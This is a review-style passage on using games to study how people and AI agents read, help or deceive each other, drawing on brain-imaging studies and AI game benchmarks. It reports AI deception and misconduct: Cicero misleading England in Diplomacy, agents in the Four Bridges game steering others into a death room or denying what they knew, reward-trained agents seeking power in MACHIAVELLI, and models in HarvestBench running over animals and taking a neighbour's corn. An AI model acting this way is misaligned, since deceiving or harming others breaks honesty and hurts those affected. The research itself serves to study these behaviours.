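In 2022, a team at Meta described Cicero, the first program to play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, at a human level. Cicero predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversation so far. It then planned a move for itself and one for its partner, and a language model wrote messages to fit that plan. The planner favoured both moves likely to succeed and moves a person might plausibly make. Like Hanabi, Diplomacy depends on cooperation, and a program trained only by playing itself wouldn't have learned how people form alliances.

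Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It scored more than twice the average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest because it wrote messages to match the moves it planned at the time. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) examined game records and disagreed in *AI deception*. In one game Cicero, playing France, planned with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there.

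The two sides are partly applying different standards. Cicero made a new plan every turn, so it could send a sincere message and then break its promise when it found a better move, which isn't a lie by Meta's standard. The North Sea message is much harder to defend, because Cicero had already made its arrangement with Germany when it reassured England. The message misled England, whatever Cicero's designers intended. However, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, and concluded that Cicero won through strategy and had difficulty with both deception and persuasion.

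The argument about Cicero also applies to people. A game log may show that a player promised support on one turn and attacked on the next, but not whether the player had already decided to attack when making the promise. Researchers can in principle look up the plan behind each of Cicero's messages, but a human player would have to tell them.

For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov, Cheng and colleagues asked Diplomacy players to mark each message they sent as truthful or deceptive, and each message they received as believable or not. Comparing the two sets of labels shows which lies were believed and which honest messages aroused suspicion. The method depends on players being honest with the experimenter, but they have little reason to lie about their labels.

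Lies were rare, at about one message in twenty. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 games, or about 130 a game. A person who sent as many and lied at that rate would tell six or seven lies a game. Games in Cicero's league took up to two hours, so ten hours of play would yield only about 33 lies, all different from one another, compared with 150 useful plays from Hanabi.

Starting volunteers partway through a game of Diplomacy could cut each trial from hours to minutes. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training, and a way to study key moments by replaying them from the same position. Researchers could similarly give every volunteer the same board, the same alliances and the same tempting chance to attack an ally. But the volunteers wouldn't have spent an hour building the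 alliance, and betraying an ally someone else made may feel quite different from betraying their own.

Having players choose from prepared messages would make the full game of Diplomacy easier to play in a scanner but remove much of the persuasion. EEG or fNIRS caps would let people type normally, although the continual small movements of typing could add noise to the recording.

### Minecraft

Minecraft puts players in a world of blocks that they can dig up, combine into tools and build with. The game has no required goal. Players have to choose what to do and plan long sequences of steps. If they build together, they also have to divide the work and keep track of what the others are doing.

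This freedom makes the log hard to interpret. A Hanabi log contains a few dozen moves, each with a clear result, whereas a Minecraft player may wander across a field for a minute because they are exploring, lost or waiting for a friend. Software like the logger Lu and Barbour released can mark physical events, such as when a player places a block, opens a chest or attacks another player. These markers don't show whether a player who takes iron from a shared chest is stealing it or fetching it for a partner.

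For *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to play Minecraft for about 2,000 hours while software logged their keyboard and mouse input. They used these recordings to train a network to infer a player's actions from video alone. They then used it to label the actions in 70,000 hours of online videos, and trained a second network to imitate them. After additional training with reinforcement learning, the second network could make diamond tools, which take a skilled player more than 20 minutes and thousands of actions.

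*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which needed much less data. It learned a simulation of the game from about 2,500 hours of the recorded play, then practised inside that simulation. It found diamonds in the real game without ever having practised there, though in fewer than 1% of attempts.

Those 2,500 hours are five times the proposed target for brain recordings, and collecting them required only ordinary computers. They show how much data it took to teach an agent to play Minecraft alone, and neither system had to work out what a partner believed.

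Researchers can build that requirement into the game. *MINDCRAFT* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021) gave pairs of players a shared goal, such as making an emerald block, but split the recipe and the tools between them. Neither player could finish alone, and they could talk only by typing. Every 75 seconds the game paused and each player answered three questions. One player might have to say whether they had made blue wool, while the other had to say whether they thought their partner had. Comparing the answers shows whether one player's belief about the other is right.

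Across 100 games averaging about seven minutes, the pairs agreed about 80% of the time on which materials they had already made. They were much worse at knowing what their partner was doing at that moment, though agreement on this rose from about 12% at the start of a game to over 60% by the end. When players misjudged their partner's current task, they had usually exchanged fewer messages beforehand. In a pilot study, splitting both the recipe and the tools between players raised the average number of messages from 10 to 28, so researchers can adjust how much the players have to rely on each other.

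The question may be what prompts a player to think about the partner at all, so the answers are less reliable records of what players believed than Bara and colleagues assume. The pauses also interrupt the activity researchers want to record. Still, the answers are direct labels of one person's beliefs about another, gathered during play, which neither poker nor Hanabi provides.

Of the four games, Minecraft is the hardest to play in a scanner because of its controls. The view also changes constantly as the player moves, which causes strong activity in visual areas that has nothing to do with the partner. Caps that record brain activity are more practical than a scanner, as the Arizona rescue missions showed.

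### Which game for which question?

| | Cooperation or conflict | Communication | Length | Ease of labelling | Fit with a scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | Pure cooperation | Limited hints | About 25 minutes | High: exact literal probabilities | Good |
| Poker | Pure conflict | Bets only | Under a minute a hand | High for cards and bets, lower for intentions | Very good, with few buttons |
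| Diplomacy | Shifting alliances | Free, private messages | Up to two hours in fast online games | Low, unless players mark their own lies | Poor, because of typing |
| Minecraft | Mostly cooperation, depending on the task | Typing or speech | No fixed end; about 7 minutes in *MINDCRAFT* | Low, unless the task is designed for it | Poor, because of the controls |

Hanabi is the best choice for studying how people infer what a partner means, and a new project should start with a two-player version in a scanner. Poker is better for studying how people judge risk and adapt to an opponent who hides information, but it should not be the main test of theory of mind unless the opponents' styles differ. Diplomacy suits questions about trust and promises, and Minecraft suits questions about how people plan and share work over several minutes.

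All four games are more complicated than some of these questions require. A researcher studying what happens in the brain when someone breaks a promise could use a short exchange in which one player promises to share some money with another and then decides whether to do it. Each exchange would take about a minute, so ten hours would produce hundreds of promises. Neuroscientists have studied exchanges like this for years.

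The cooking game Overcooked has advantages over Minecraft for measuring real-time coordination. Two players share a small kitchen and have to prepare and deliver dishes without getting in each other's way, using only four directions and one action button. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) measured how badly a person and an AI partner were coordinating by the number of collisions per delivery. Software can count these without any information about what either was thinking. Chirra and colleagues used a newer version that includes kitchens where partners have to settle on a convention as they play. The action is too quick for fMRI to separate one decision from the next, but EEG could follow it.

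Simpler games lose some of the appeal of using games at all, because few people would enjoy playing Leduc hold'em or a promise game for ten hours. A sensible compromise is to add about an hour of the simple game to the short standard tasks each volunteer does, and spend the remaining time on the richer game.

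## What happens in the brain when players read, help or deceive each other?

Neuroscientists have learned a lot about social reasoning from games simple enough that they can calculate what a player should believe about an opponent after each round. They then look for brain activity that rises and falls with these calculated values.

### Bluffing a person and bluffing a computer

In a study published in *Science* in 2012, McKell Carter, Scott Huettel and colleagues at Duke University scanned 18 people as they played a simplified form of poker. The players were novices, and before the game they saw a picture of each opponent, which was either a person or a computer. When they had a weak hand, they bluffed 54% of the time on average, according to *Brain's bluff* (Singer, 2012).

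The researchers tested how well activity in different parts of the brain predicted whether a player would bluff. Scientific American's *Brain Bluffs Humans Differently Than Machines* reports that most of the regions earlier studies had linked to social interaction were active whether the player faced a person or a computer. The exception was the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet at the side of the head. Activity there helped predict whether a player would bluff a person, but not whether they would bluff a computer.

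The TPJ is also involved in attention, so this doesn't show that it is where people think about other minds. Carter believes that it combines the two, and told Singer that it "seems to be engaged only when a player finds their opponent interesting". Live Science's *Brain Region Turns on in Social Situations* adds that the effect appeared only in players who rated the human as the better opponent. The players may therefore have been responding to an opponent worth watching, whether or not it had a mind. The result also needs repeating, because it held for only some of the 18 people.

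Human and computer opponents can differ in several ways at once, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. Ogawa and Kameda (2019), in *Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction*, scanned people playing an economic game against a human, a program that learned from their choices, and a program with fixed probabilities. People played similarly against the human and the learning program, but very differently against the fixed program. An opponent that adapts may therefore be enough to make people play strategically.

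People's beliefs about their opponent also affect how well they play. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had people play against programs that reasoned about their opponent's beliefs. Participants who thought they were playing one another beat these programs, while those who thought they were gambling, as in a casino, lost to them.

A better-controlled poker experiment would use one adaptive program and tell players it was a person in some rounds and a computer in others. Any difference in brain activity would come from the player's belief or from any change in play it caused. The drawback is that the researchers would have to deceive their volunteers.

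### Allowing for your own influence

A poker player who bluffs too often teaches the table to call. Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty studied this kind of influence with the inspection game, in which an employer decides whether to inspect and an employee decides whether to work. These were the payoffs:

| | Employer inspects | Employer doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Employee works | Employee gets 50 cents, employer nothing | Employee gets nothing, employer 100 cents |
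| Employee shirks | Employee gets nothing, employer 25 cents | Employee gets 50 cents, employer nothing |

*Model-Based Decision Making in the Human Brain* (Hampton, 2007) describes 16 pairs of strangers who played a game while one member of each pair was scanned. The researchers discarded one pair for colluding, leaving 15 scans.

They compared three rules that players might follow. A player using simple reinforcement learning repeats whatever has been paying well. A player using "fictitious play" tracks how often the opponent makes each choice and responds to that. A player using the influence rule also allows for how the opponent will react to the player's own last move. For the employer, the influence rule is

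$$p^*_{t+1}=p^*_t+\eta_1(P_t-p^*_t)-4\beta\eta_2\,p^*_t(1-p^*_t)(Q_t-q^{**}_t)$$

where *p*\* is the employer's estimate of the chance that the employee will work. *P* is 1 if the employee has just worked and 0 if not. *Q* is 1 if the employer has just skipped the inspection and 0 if not, and *q*\*\* is the employer's guess at how likely the employee thought that was. The weights η<sub>1</sub> and η<sub>2</sub> set how much each correction counts, and β sets how reliably players choose the option that looks better.

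Suppose the employer thinks the employee works half the time, inspects, and catches the employee shirking. With both weights at 0.2, β at 1 and *q*\*\* at 0.6 (values invented for this example), the first correction lowers the estimate by 0.10 to 0.40, because the employee shirked. Fictitious play makes only this correction. But the inspection surprised the employee, and an employee who now expects more inspections has a reason to work. The second correction accounts for this by adding 0.12, which raises the estimate to 0.52.

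Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, tracked the reward that players should have expected under the influence rule. Activity at the back of the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the temporal lobe, tracked the second correction. *The social brain* links that result to earlier evidence that this area is more active when other people behave unexpectedly.

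The most convincing test compared the rules in situations where their predictions differed. Under reinforcement learning and fictitious play, players expect less reward on average when they switch actions than when they repeat the last one. Under the influence rule, they expect more when they switch, especially if they are the employee. Employees' medial prefrontal activity was higher when they switched, as the influence rule predicts.

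The behavioural evidence is much weaker. The researchers fitted each rule to a player's first 70 choices and tested it on the last 30. The average log-likelihood per choice was −0.674 for the influence rule, −0.685 for fictitious play and −0.687 for reinforcement learning, while random guessing would score −0.693. The influence rule's score corresponds to a probability of about 51% for the choice the player actually made. Good players of this game try to be unpredictable, so no rule could do very well. Still, the brain analysis depends on a quantity that explains very little of what the players did.

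*Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people need the medial prefrontal cortex for this kind of reasoning. In the study, 33 people with damage to that region played 150 rounds as the employee. The study compared them with 16 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 73 who had none. Everyone played against the same algorithm but believed it was a person they had met anonymously.

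The people with medial prefrontal damage earned as much as the others and gave about the same weight to their own influence. They were slower because, according to a model of their response times, they needed more evidence before committing to a choice. The medial prefrontal signal in the scanner may therefore reflect decision-making, and the reasoning about the opponent may happen elsewhere or in several places at once.

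The estimates of influence are uncertain here too. The influence rule fitted the choices and response times better than reinforcement learning, but by an average of only about one point on a score of about 306. That difference is too small to tell which rule a typical patient was using. However, players with a higher influence weight earned more (correlation 0.52), so the weight measures something related to success in the game.

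### How many steps ahead?

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each settle for a rabbit alone. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Whether to risk it depends on what your partner will do, and that depends on what your partner thinks you will do.

In *Neural Mechanisms of Belief Inference during Cooperative Games*, Yoshida and colleagues (2010) scanned people playing a hunting game with a computer program that varied how many steps of reasoning about the other player it used. From the moves, they calculated how uncertain a player should be about the program's strategy. This uncertainty is highest when every depth of reasoning seems equally likely, and it falls as the program's moves rule some out. Activity in the front part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked this uncertainty. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex,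 on the upper side of the frontal lobes, tracked the depth of the player's own strategy, though this may partly reflect the extra mental effort that deeper strategies take.

In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) studied the same ability with rock-paper-scissors. An opponent who reasons at level 0 and has been playing paper a lot will keep playing it. An opponent at level 1 expects you to repeat your favourite move and plays whatever beats it. An opponent at level 2 expects you to reason at level 1 and plays whatever beats the move you would then choose. To win, you have to work out the opponent's level and play one level higher.

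The researchers' model starts with a belief about the opponent's level and revises it after each round with Bayes' rule. They measured the size of each revision with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In its usual form,

$$D=\sum_k b_t(k)\,\ln\frac{b_t(k)}{b_{t-1}(k)}$$

where *b*<sub>t</sub>(*k*) is the probability that the opponent is at level *k* after round *t*. If a player starts with a probability of one third for each of three levels and then moves to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, *D* is 0.46. If the next round shifts these only to 0.08, 0.84 and 0.08, *D* is about 0.005. The player has learned something important about the opponent in the first of these rounds and almost nothing in the second.

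In behavioural tests with 553 people, this model explained choices better than the alternatives, including Hampton's influence rule. Fifty people then played in a scanner against programs at levels 0, 1 and 2, believing they faced a new human opponent every 40 rounds. Larger revisions coincided with more activity in the TPJ on both sides of the brain, in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, and in the anterior insula, which lies in a fold beneath the frontal and temporal lobes.

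The researchers also trained a decoder to estimate the size of the revision from activity across the whole brain, and tested it on people whose data they had not used to train it. Its estimates had an average within-person correlation of 0.82 with the revisions that the model calculated, and a correlation of 0.49 when the researchers pooled everyone's data. They then applied the decoder without retraining to 47 other people, from a more diverse group, and the average within-person correlation was 0.67.

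That is unusually good evidence that a brain signal for reading an opponent is similar from one person to the next. The results also suggest that researchers should look at more than one brain region. When the decoder used only regions associated with theory of mind, the original correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.65, and with the pattern in the TPJ alone, the decoder could not estimate the revisions at all.

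But the decoder was estimating a quantity that the researchers had already calculated from the game log. Its success shows that the brain recording reflects the revision, but doesn't show that the recording provides information missing from the log. Carter's poker study came closer to testing whether brain recordings provide extra information, because it used brain activity to predict a choice.

### Learning from someone with different tastes

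People can also learn by watching someone who knows more than they do. If a friend who hates spicy food keeps ordering the same dish, you can infer that it is mild. If you like spice, you can then avoid that dish instead of copying your friend. Inferring the rewards behind someone's choices is called inverse reinforcement learning.

*Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 43 people in a scanner. Participants first learned the food preferences of two other players, one with tastes like their own and one with opposite tastes. They then watched each player choose between slot machines that gave out foods with different probabilities, but couldn't see which food came out. On a third of the trials, the participants chose a machine themselves, knowing they might have to eat what it gave them.

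The value of a machine to the other player is

$$V_{\text{other}}(m)=\sum_o P(o\mid m)\,u_{\text{other}}(o)$$

where *P*(*o* | *m*) is the chance that machine *m* gives food *o*, and *u* is how much the other player likes that food. A participant who has worked out the probabilities can replace the other player's tastes with their own and choose accordingly.

Participants chose their own best machine about equally often whichever player they had watched. Collette and colleagues also tested a version of the copying strategy that reversed its preferences after observing the player with opposite tastes. Inverse reinforcement learning still explained the choices better, mostly because it accounted for how differently people treated the middle machine, which stays in the middle when the order is reversed.

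Collette and colleagues found that activity in the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked each machine's value to the player being watched, even when that player's tastes were the opposite of the participant's. They found no region that tracked the machine's value to the participant while the participant was watching. This design rules out the participant's own expected reward as an explanation more cleanly than Hanabi can, because when tastes were opposite, a machine that was good for the other player was bad for the participant.

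Hanabi players make a similar inference from a partner's hints, but the partners always want the same thing, so a Hanabi study would lack the difference in tastes that made this result easy to interpret. A researcher could restore that difference by giving one partner a private bonus for a particular colour.

### Single neurons in monkeys

Researchers need recordings from individual neurons to tell whether the same cells respond to your own choice and to your guess about someone else's, because an fMRI signal pools the activity of huge numbers of neurons. Most single-neuron recordings made during social games come from monkeys.

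In a 2015 study in *Cell*, Keren Haroush and Ziv Williams of Harvard Medical School recorded brain activity in rhesus macaques as they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for juice. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. According to Science News' *Brain cells predict opponent’s move in game-playing monkeys*, the activity of some neurons reflected the other monkey's choices in earlier rounds and predicted its next choice with 79.4% accuracy.

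This result is less impressive if the monkeys defected in most rounds, because always guessing defection would then also be right most of the time. The other monkey's next move also depends partly on the history of play, which both animals know. A neuron that only reflects this history would therefore predict the move too, even if the monkey had no idea of the other's intentions.

*Neuronal correlates of strategic cooperation in monkeys* (2020) studied monkeys playing a version of chicken, a game in which the worst outcome occurs when neither player gives way. Neurons in the middle of the superior temporal sulcus carried information about the payoffs and the other player's intentions and likely actions. Some responded selectively to rewards earned by cooperating. This gives some support to Hampton's result, which also involved the superior temporal sulcus, but in a different part of it and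 a different species.

### When two brains rise and fall together

All the results so far come from recording one player at a time. Recording several players at once is called hyperscanning, and most researchers who do it look for synchrony, meaning that the players' brain signals change together.

For slow signals such as fNIRS, they can correlate one player's readings with another's over a stretch of play. For EEG, a common measure is the phase-locking value:

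$$\text{PLV}=\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}e^{\,i(\phi_A(t)-\phi_B(t))}\right|$$

Here φ<sub>A</sub>(*t*) and φ<sub>B</sub>(*t*) are the points that the two players' brain rhythms have reached in their cycles at moment *t*, and *N* is the number of moments. If one rhythm always runs a quarter of a cycle behind the other, the value is 1. If the rhythms are unrelated, the value tends towards 0 as the recording gets longer, averaging about 0.18 over 25 independent moments and 0.03 over 1,000. A short recording can therefore make two people look more synchronised than they are.

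A more serious problem is that two people who see and hear the same things will have similar brain activity, whether or not they are thinking about each other. Suppose each player's signal is a response *s* to shared events plus unrelated activity *e* of their own. The correlation between the players is then

$$r=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where the σ<sup>2</sup> terms are the variances of the two parts. If shared events account for 30% of the variance in each player, the correlation is 0.30 without any meeting of minds. Moving at the same time has a similar effect, and so does a tense moment that speeds up everyone's heartbeat. The heartbeat is a particular problem for fNIRS, because the light passes through blood in the scalp on its way to the brain.

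Researchers often compare real partners with pairs made up of people from different teams. This removes similarities that come from the task in general, such as everybody concentrating harder at the start. But only real partners see the same events at the same moment, such as a wall collapsing, so their brain activity would still look more synchronised.

With a good game log, researchers could test more strictly whether synchrony between players' brains depends on working together. They could use an encoding model to predict each player's brain activity from what that player saw, heard and did, subtract the prediction, and correlate what is left between players. They could also record someone who watches one player's screen and listens to the conversation without taking part. If this observer's brain activity matches the player's as closely as a teammate's does, the synchrony doesn't depend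 on working together.

In the Minecraft rescue missions, Pyarelal and colleagues found no consistent link between synchrony and a team's score. Even a consistent link would have been hard to interpret. Teammates who stayed together would have seen and heard more of the same things, which could raise their synchrony, and staying together may itself have helped or hurt the rescue.

Different forms of synchrony may also have different effects. Sobeh (2026), in *Two Distinct Interbrain Synchrony Mechanisms Carry Opposite Consequences for Collective Decision Accuracy*, used fNIRS to record 54 pairs cooperating on a two-armed bandit, a task in which players repeatedly choose between two options and learn which gives better rewards. As the title indicates, one form of synchrony was associated with more accurate joint decisions and the other with less accurate ones. Partners' brain activity can synchronise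 because they are pooling what they know or because they are making the same mistake, so a single synchrony score is a poor measure of cooperation.

### From short games to long ones

In short games, people revise their beliefs about other players as they go, and fMRI can detect brain activity related to those revisions. This is probably also true of longer games such as Hanabi and poker, where a player can learn about someone from a partner's odd hint or an opponent's unexpected call. It is much less clear that the brain activity will look the same, because Buergi and colleagues tested their decoder on new people but on the same kind of game.

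That would be easy to check by having each volunteer play a few 40-round games of rock-paper-scissors in the scanner before starting on Hanabi or poker. If the decoder's estimates also rise when a Hanabi partner breaks a pattern, but not when the player draws a surprising card, the decoder has picked up something general about reading people. If they rise in both cases, it is probably responding to surprise. Buergi and colleagues controlled for surprise about the opponent's moves, but their game had no cards to draw.

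Activity in a brain region usually linked to theory of mind is a poor substitute for this test. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, notes that researchers still disagree about whether the brain has any structures specialised for theory of mind. A rock-paper-scissors player has little to attend to except the opponent, but a Minecraft player's attention keeps moving between the terrain, the tools and the teammates, and any of these could cause a burst of activity in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ).

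Diplomacy is even harder to study this way, because nobody has a formula for what a player should believe about an ally after an hour of negotiation. A program that predicts people's moves, as Cicero did, could provide a rough estimate. If the program predicted a 5% chance that an ally would attack, and the ally did, the surprise, measured as the negative natural logarithm of that chance, would be 3.0. With a predicted chance of 60%, it would be only 0.5. Researchers could look for brain activity that follows this number, but it would be based on the program's prediction, and a trusting player might be far more surprised.

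Long games also produce fewer useful moments than their length suggests. In rock-paper-scissors, revisions shrank steadily over the 40 rounds with each opponent, as people worked out whom they were facing. A player who spends ten hours with the same partner may do most of the learning in the first hour. Changing partners often would prompt more revisions, but it would prevent the long relationships that make a betrayal in Diplomacy hurt, which the short games also lacked.

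## Can a game measure ethical behaviour?

If researchers label moments in a game "deception", "betrayal" or "killing" and look for the brain activity behind them, they might only be recording ordinary play. The rules of poker allow bluffing. Diplomacy players know that their opponents might break promises, and a Minecraft player who kills a villager harms nobody, because the villager is software.

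Mineault and colleagues want games that involve ethical behaviour. Their plan therefore depends on some link between how people act in a game and how they treat one another outside it.

### Do players leave their morals behind?

Some researchers think that play suspends ordinary morality. Shafer describes their theory, moral management, which is meant to explain why decent people enjoy violent games. According to the theory, cues in the story, such as an enemy who attacked first, help players switch off the disapproval they would normally feel. If the theory is right, killing many enemies in a shooting game shows that a player likes such games but doesn't measure their ethics.

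Others think people bring their values into games. For *Mirrored morality* (2012), 75 people filled in a questionnaire about their moral values and then played the first act of *Fallout 3*, a role-playing game set after a nuclear war. Most made moral choices and treated the game's characters much as they would treat real people.

*Gut or game?* (Joeckel, Bowman and Dogruel, 2012) tested the idea with an experiment. According to *Moral Intuitions And Video Game Decisions*, a reader's notes on the study, the researchers told players they were evaluating a game, which contained six scenarios. Five each tested a different moral value (avoiding harm, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and purity), and the sixth was neutral. Players were less likely to violate the values that a questionnaire had shown to be important to them. The researchers also predicted that players would choose more or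 less at random when a value meant little to them. *Elderly people and morality in virtual worlds*, by Dogruel, Joeckel and Bowman, used a similar design with 116 older people in the United States and Germany, for whom a virtual world would be new.

So people's values affect some of their choices in games. But the victims in these studies were fictional, and a player can spare a character for practical reasons, such as fear that the game will punish the killing later. A game's scoring system can also influence the choice. Neuroscience News' *Gaming Our Morality* describes *The Great Fire*, a story game from Macquarie University with a meter that rates the player's morality. Players mostly ignored the meter when right and wrong were clear and relied on it when they weren't. About 10% tended to choose whatever might help them win. A researcher therefore couldn't tell from the game log whether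 a choice came from conscience, the meter or a wish to win.

Guilt would be a better sign that a player took an act seriously. Grizzard (2014) found that people who played an immoral role felt guilty, and that those who felt more guilt were more sensitive to the values they had violated. But feeling bad about hurting a fictional character is different from giving something up to protect a real person.

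### What changes when the harm is real?

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, participants could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to a stranger they had just met. Spending £1 cancelled the shock, and spending nothing sent the strongest one. At the end, a random draw could multiply their remaining money by up to ten. Participants had felt a mild shock themselves, and they watched the stranger's hand react on video. The stranger was working with the researchers, who had filmed the shocks beforehand.

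These people kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said they would keep £1.53 on average. When the researchers surveyed 88 others, 74% predicted the opposite, that people would be kinder when the money and shocks were real.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers asked the question. The people who read the description were asked whether they would keep the £20 or spend it to stop every shock, while people in the real task could compromise by paying for a weaker shock. The average and spread of the answers to the description are what you would get if two of the 26 people kept all the money and the other 24 kept none.

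A follow-up experiment avoids this problem and is more relevant to games. Fifteen people met the stranger, felt the sample shock and made 20 choices, but knew that the money and the stranger's shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people with real money. Another 18 made the same 20 imaginary choices without meeting the stranger or feeling a shock, and kept significantly less.

This is encouraging for researchers who want to use games, because it suggests that a detailed imaginary situation can bring out realistic behaviour. But the groups were small, so the true averages could still differ by about £3 if the amounts varied as much among the 15 people as among the original 20.

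In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) asked people to decide whether to give an electric shock to one mouse or let five other mice receive it. Some believed the choice was real and involved live mice, while others only imagined it. People were about twice as likely to refrain from shocking the single mouse when the choice was hypothetical. People's answers to a set of hypothetical dilemmas also didn't predict what they did with the mice.

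The finding about individuals is the bigger problem for using a game to measure ethical behaviour. Researchers could correct for everyone being a little kinder in a game than in life, but no correction will help if the people who behave well in the game aren't the ones who behave well outside it.

### Brain activity before a broken promise

Baumgartner, Fischbacher and colleagues studied real promises between people in *The Neural Circuitry of a Broken Promise* (2009) by scanning people as they played a trust game. An investor can give money to a trustee, the experimenters multiply it, and the trustee decides whether to share the proceeds. The trustees first said whether they would share, then waited to learn whether the investor trusted them, and could then keep or break their word.

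Breaking a promise was associated with more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala. The researchers interpret this as a sign of emotional conflict from suppressing an honest response. Activity in the anterior insula and parts of the frontal lobe predicted a broken promise while the trustee was still making the promise or waiting for the investor.

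This experiment suggests that a brain recording might show whether a Diplomacy player who promises support already plans to attack. But the regions involved also respond to conflict, uncertainty and strong feelings, so a trustee who is still undecided could show activity similar to that of one who has already decided to cheat.

### How AI researchers score ethics in games

For AI agents, researchers have often labelled the ethics of each action in advance. The best-known example is the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023. It contains 134 text adventures with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene, the agent reads a passage and picks an action from a list.

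*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains the three kinds of label. Ethical violations include deception, stealing and killing. Disutility means making other characters worse off. Power-seeking covers gains in physical energy, money, social influence and influence over other characters' well-being.

They tested several agents on ten of the games. The table gives each agent's violation and power scores as percentages of the scores of an agent that picks actions at random.

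| Agent | Game points | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| RL agent trained only on reward | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| RL agent with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| The same model, with a prompt to behave ethically | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

The agent that learned only from reward earned the most points and behaved worst. The artificial conscience is a language model that estimates the harm in each action. During training, it reduces the action's Q-value if the harm is above a threshold:

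$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[h(s,a)>c]$$

*h* is the estimated harm, *c* is the threshold, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The term in brackets is 1 if the harm exceeds the threshold and 0 if not. Suppose stealing a horse has a Q-value of 10 and buying one has a Q-value of 8. A penalty of 3 for theft lowers the Q-value of stealing to 7, so the agent buys the horse.

This agent committed 35% fewer violations than the one trained only on reward and earned only 7% fewer points. Mujtaba and colleagues instead adjusted the agent's choices during play, using classifiers that recognise particular violations. At full strength, a classifier for killing cut killing to half the random agent's level, but agents fully controlled by such classifiers averaged only 11.9 points, no better than random play.

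The language model's scores mean little because it played hardly better than chance. An agent can be credited with restraint only if it could have succeeded by cheating. The total is also crude, since it counts a trespass the same as a killing.

### What newer models did

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would use fuel to avoid driving over animals. Nine models each drove two tractors to bring in corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it with no fuel penalty or go around it, which usually took two units of fuel. Hay bales also blocked the way, and flattening them had no penalty either. Hitting a rock used ten units and dented the tractor.

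The models' instructions said that the crew's score depended partly on acting morally, but didn't explain what that meant. The share of animals that models drove over ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini. All nine models avoided the rocks, so they understood the controls.

The hay bales are a useful control because without them, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol would look equally kind. Both models spared over 99% of the animals, but Terra flattened 70% of the bales, while Sol flattened only 1%. Terra treated animals differently from objects, whereas Sol seems to have avoided damaging anything.

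The scores also depended heavily on the instructions. Without the references to morality, the six reasoning models with comparable results ran over between 85% and 100% of the animals. Four lines about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 3% to 18%. All nine models also took corn from a neighbour's field, with or without the moral instruction. A low kill rate is therefore weak evidence of a general moral disposition.

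In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tested honesty with a game built on Minecraft. Four AI agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to an agent alone there, 1 point each to two agents, and nothing to three or more. The fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. Only one agent knows which room that is. Every agent is told to maximise its score, and the informed agent is also told that its knowledge is secret, but it isn't told to deceive anyone.

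The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 runs. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. This result depends a lot on the definition of deception, as did the argument over whether Cicero lied. Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it neither shares its knowledge nor uses it to help the others. Grok usually stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent someone to the death room, while the two Claude models usually proposed that room to another agent. Only one run was classified under false statements about a room's safety or about what the agent knew.

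When the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew where the death room was, deception dropped sharply in six of the eight models. But the number of runs in the false-statement category rose from 1 to 42, mostly because agents that knew the location denied knowing it, and a single deception score would have hidden this increase.

Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal substantially changed the rate for only one model, Claude Opus 5, from 100% to 76%. The models may have been indifferent to the other agents, or they may have treated the deaths as part of a game. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that a model may take the consequences of deception less seriously in a game than in real use. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a related objection to tests that give a model a role to play. An actor says false things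 on stage without trying to fool anyone, and a model playing a character may be doing the same.

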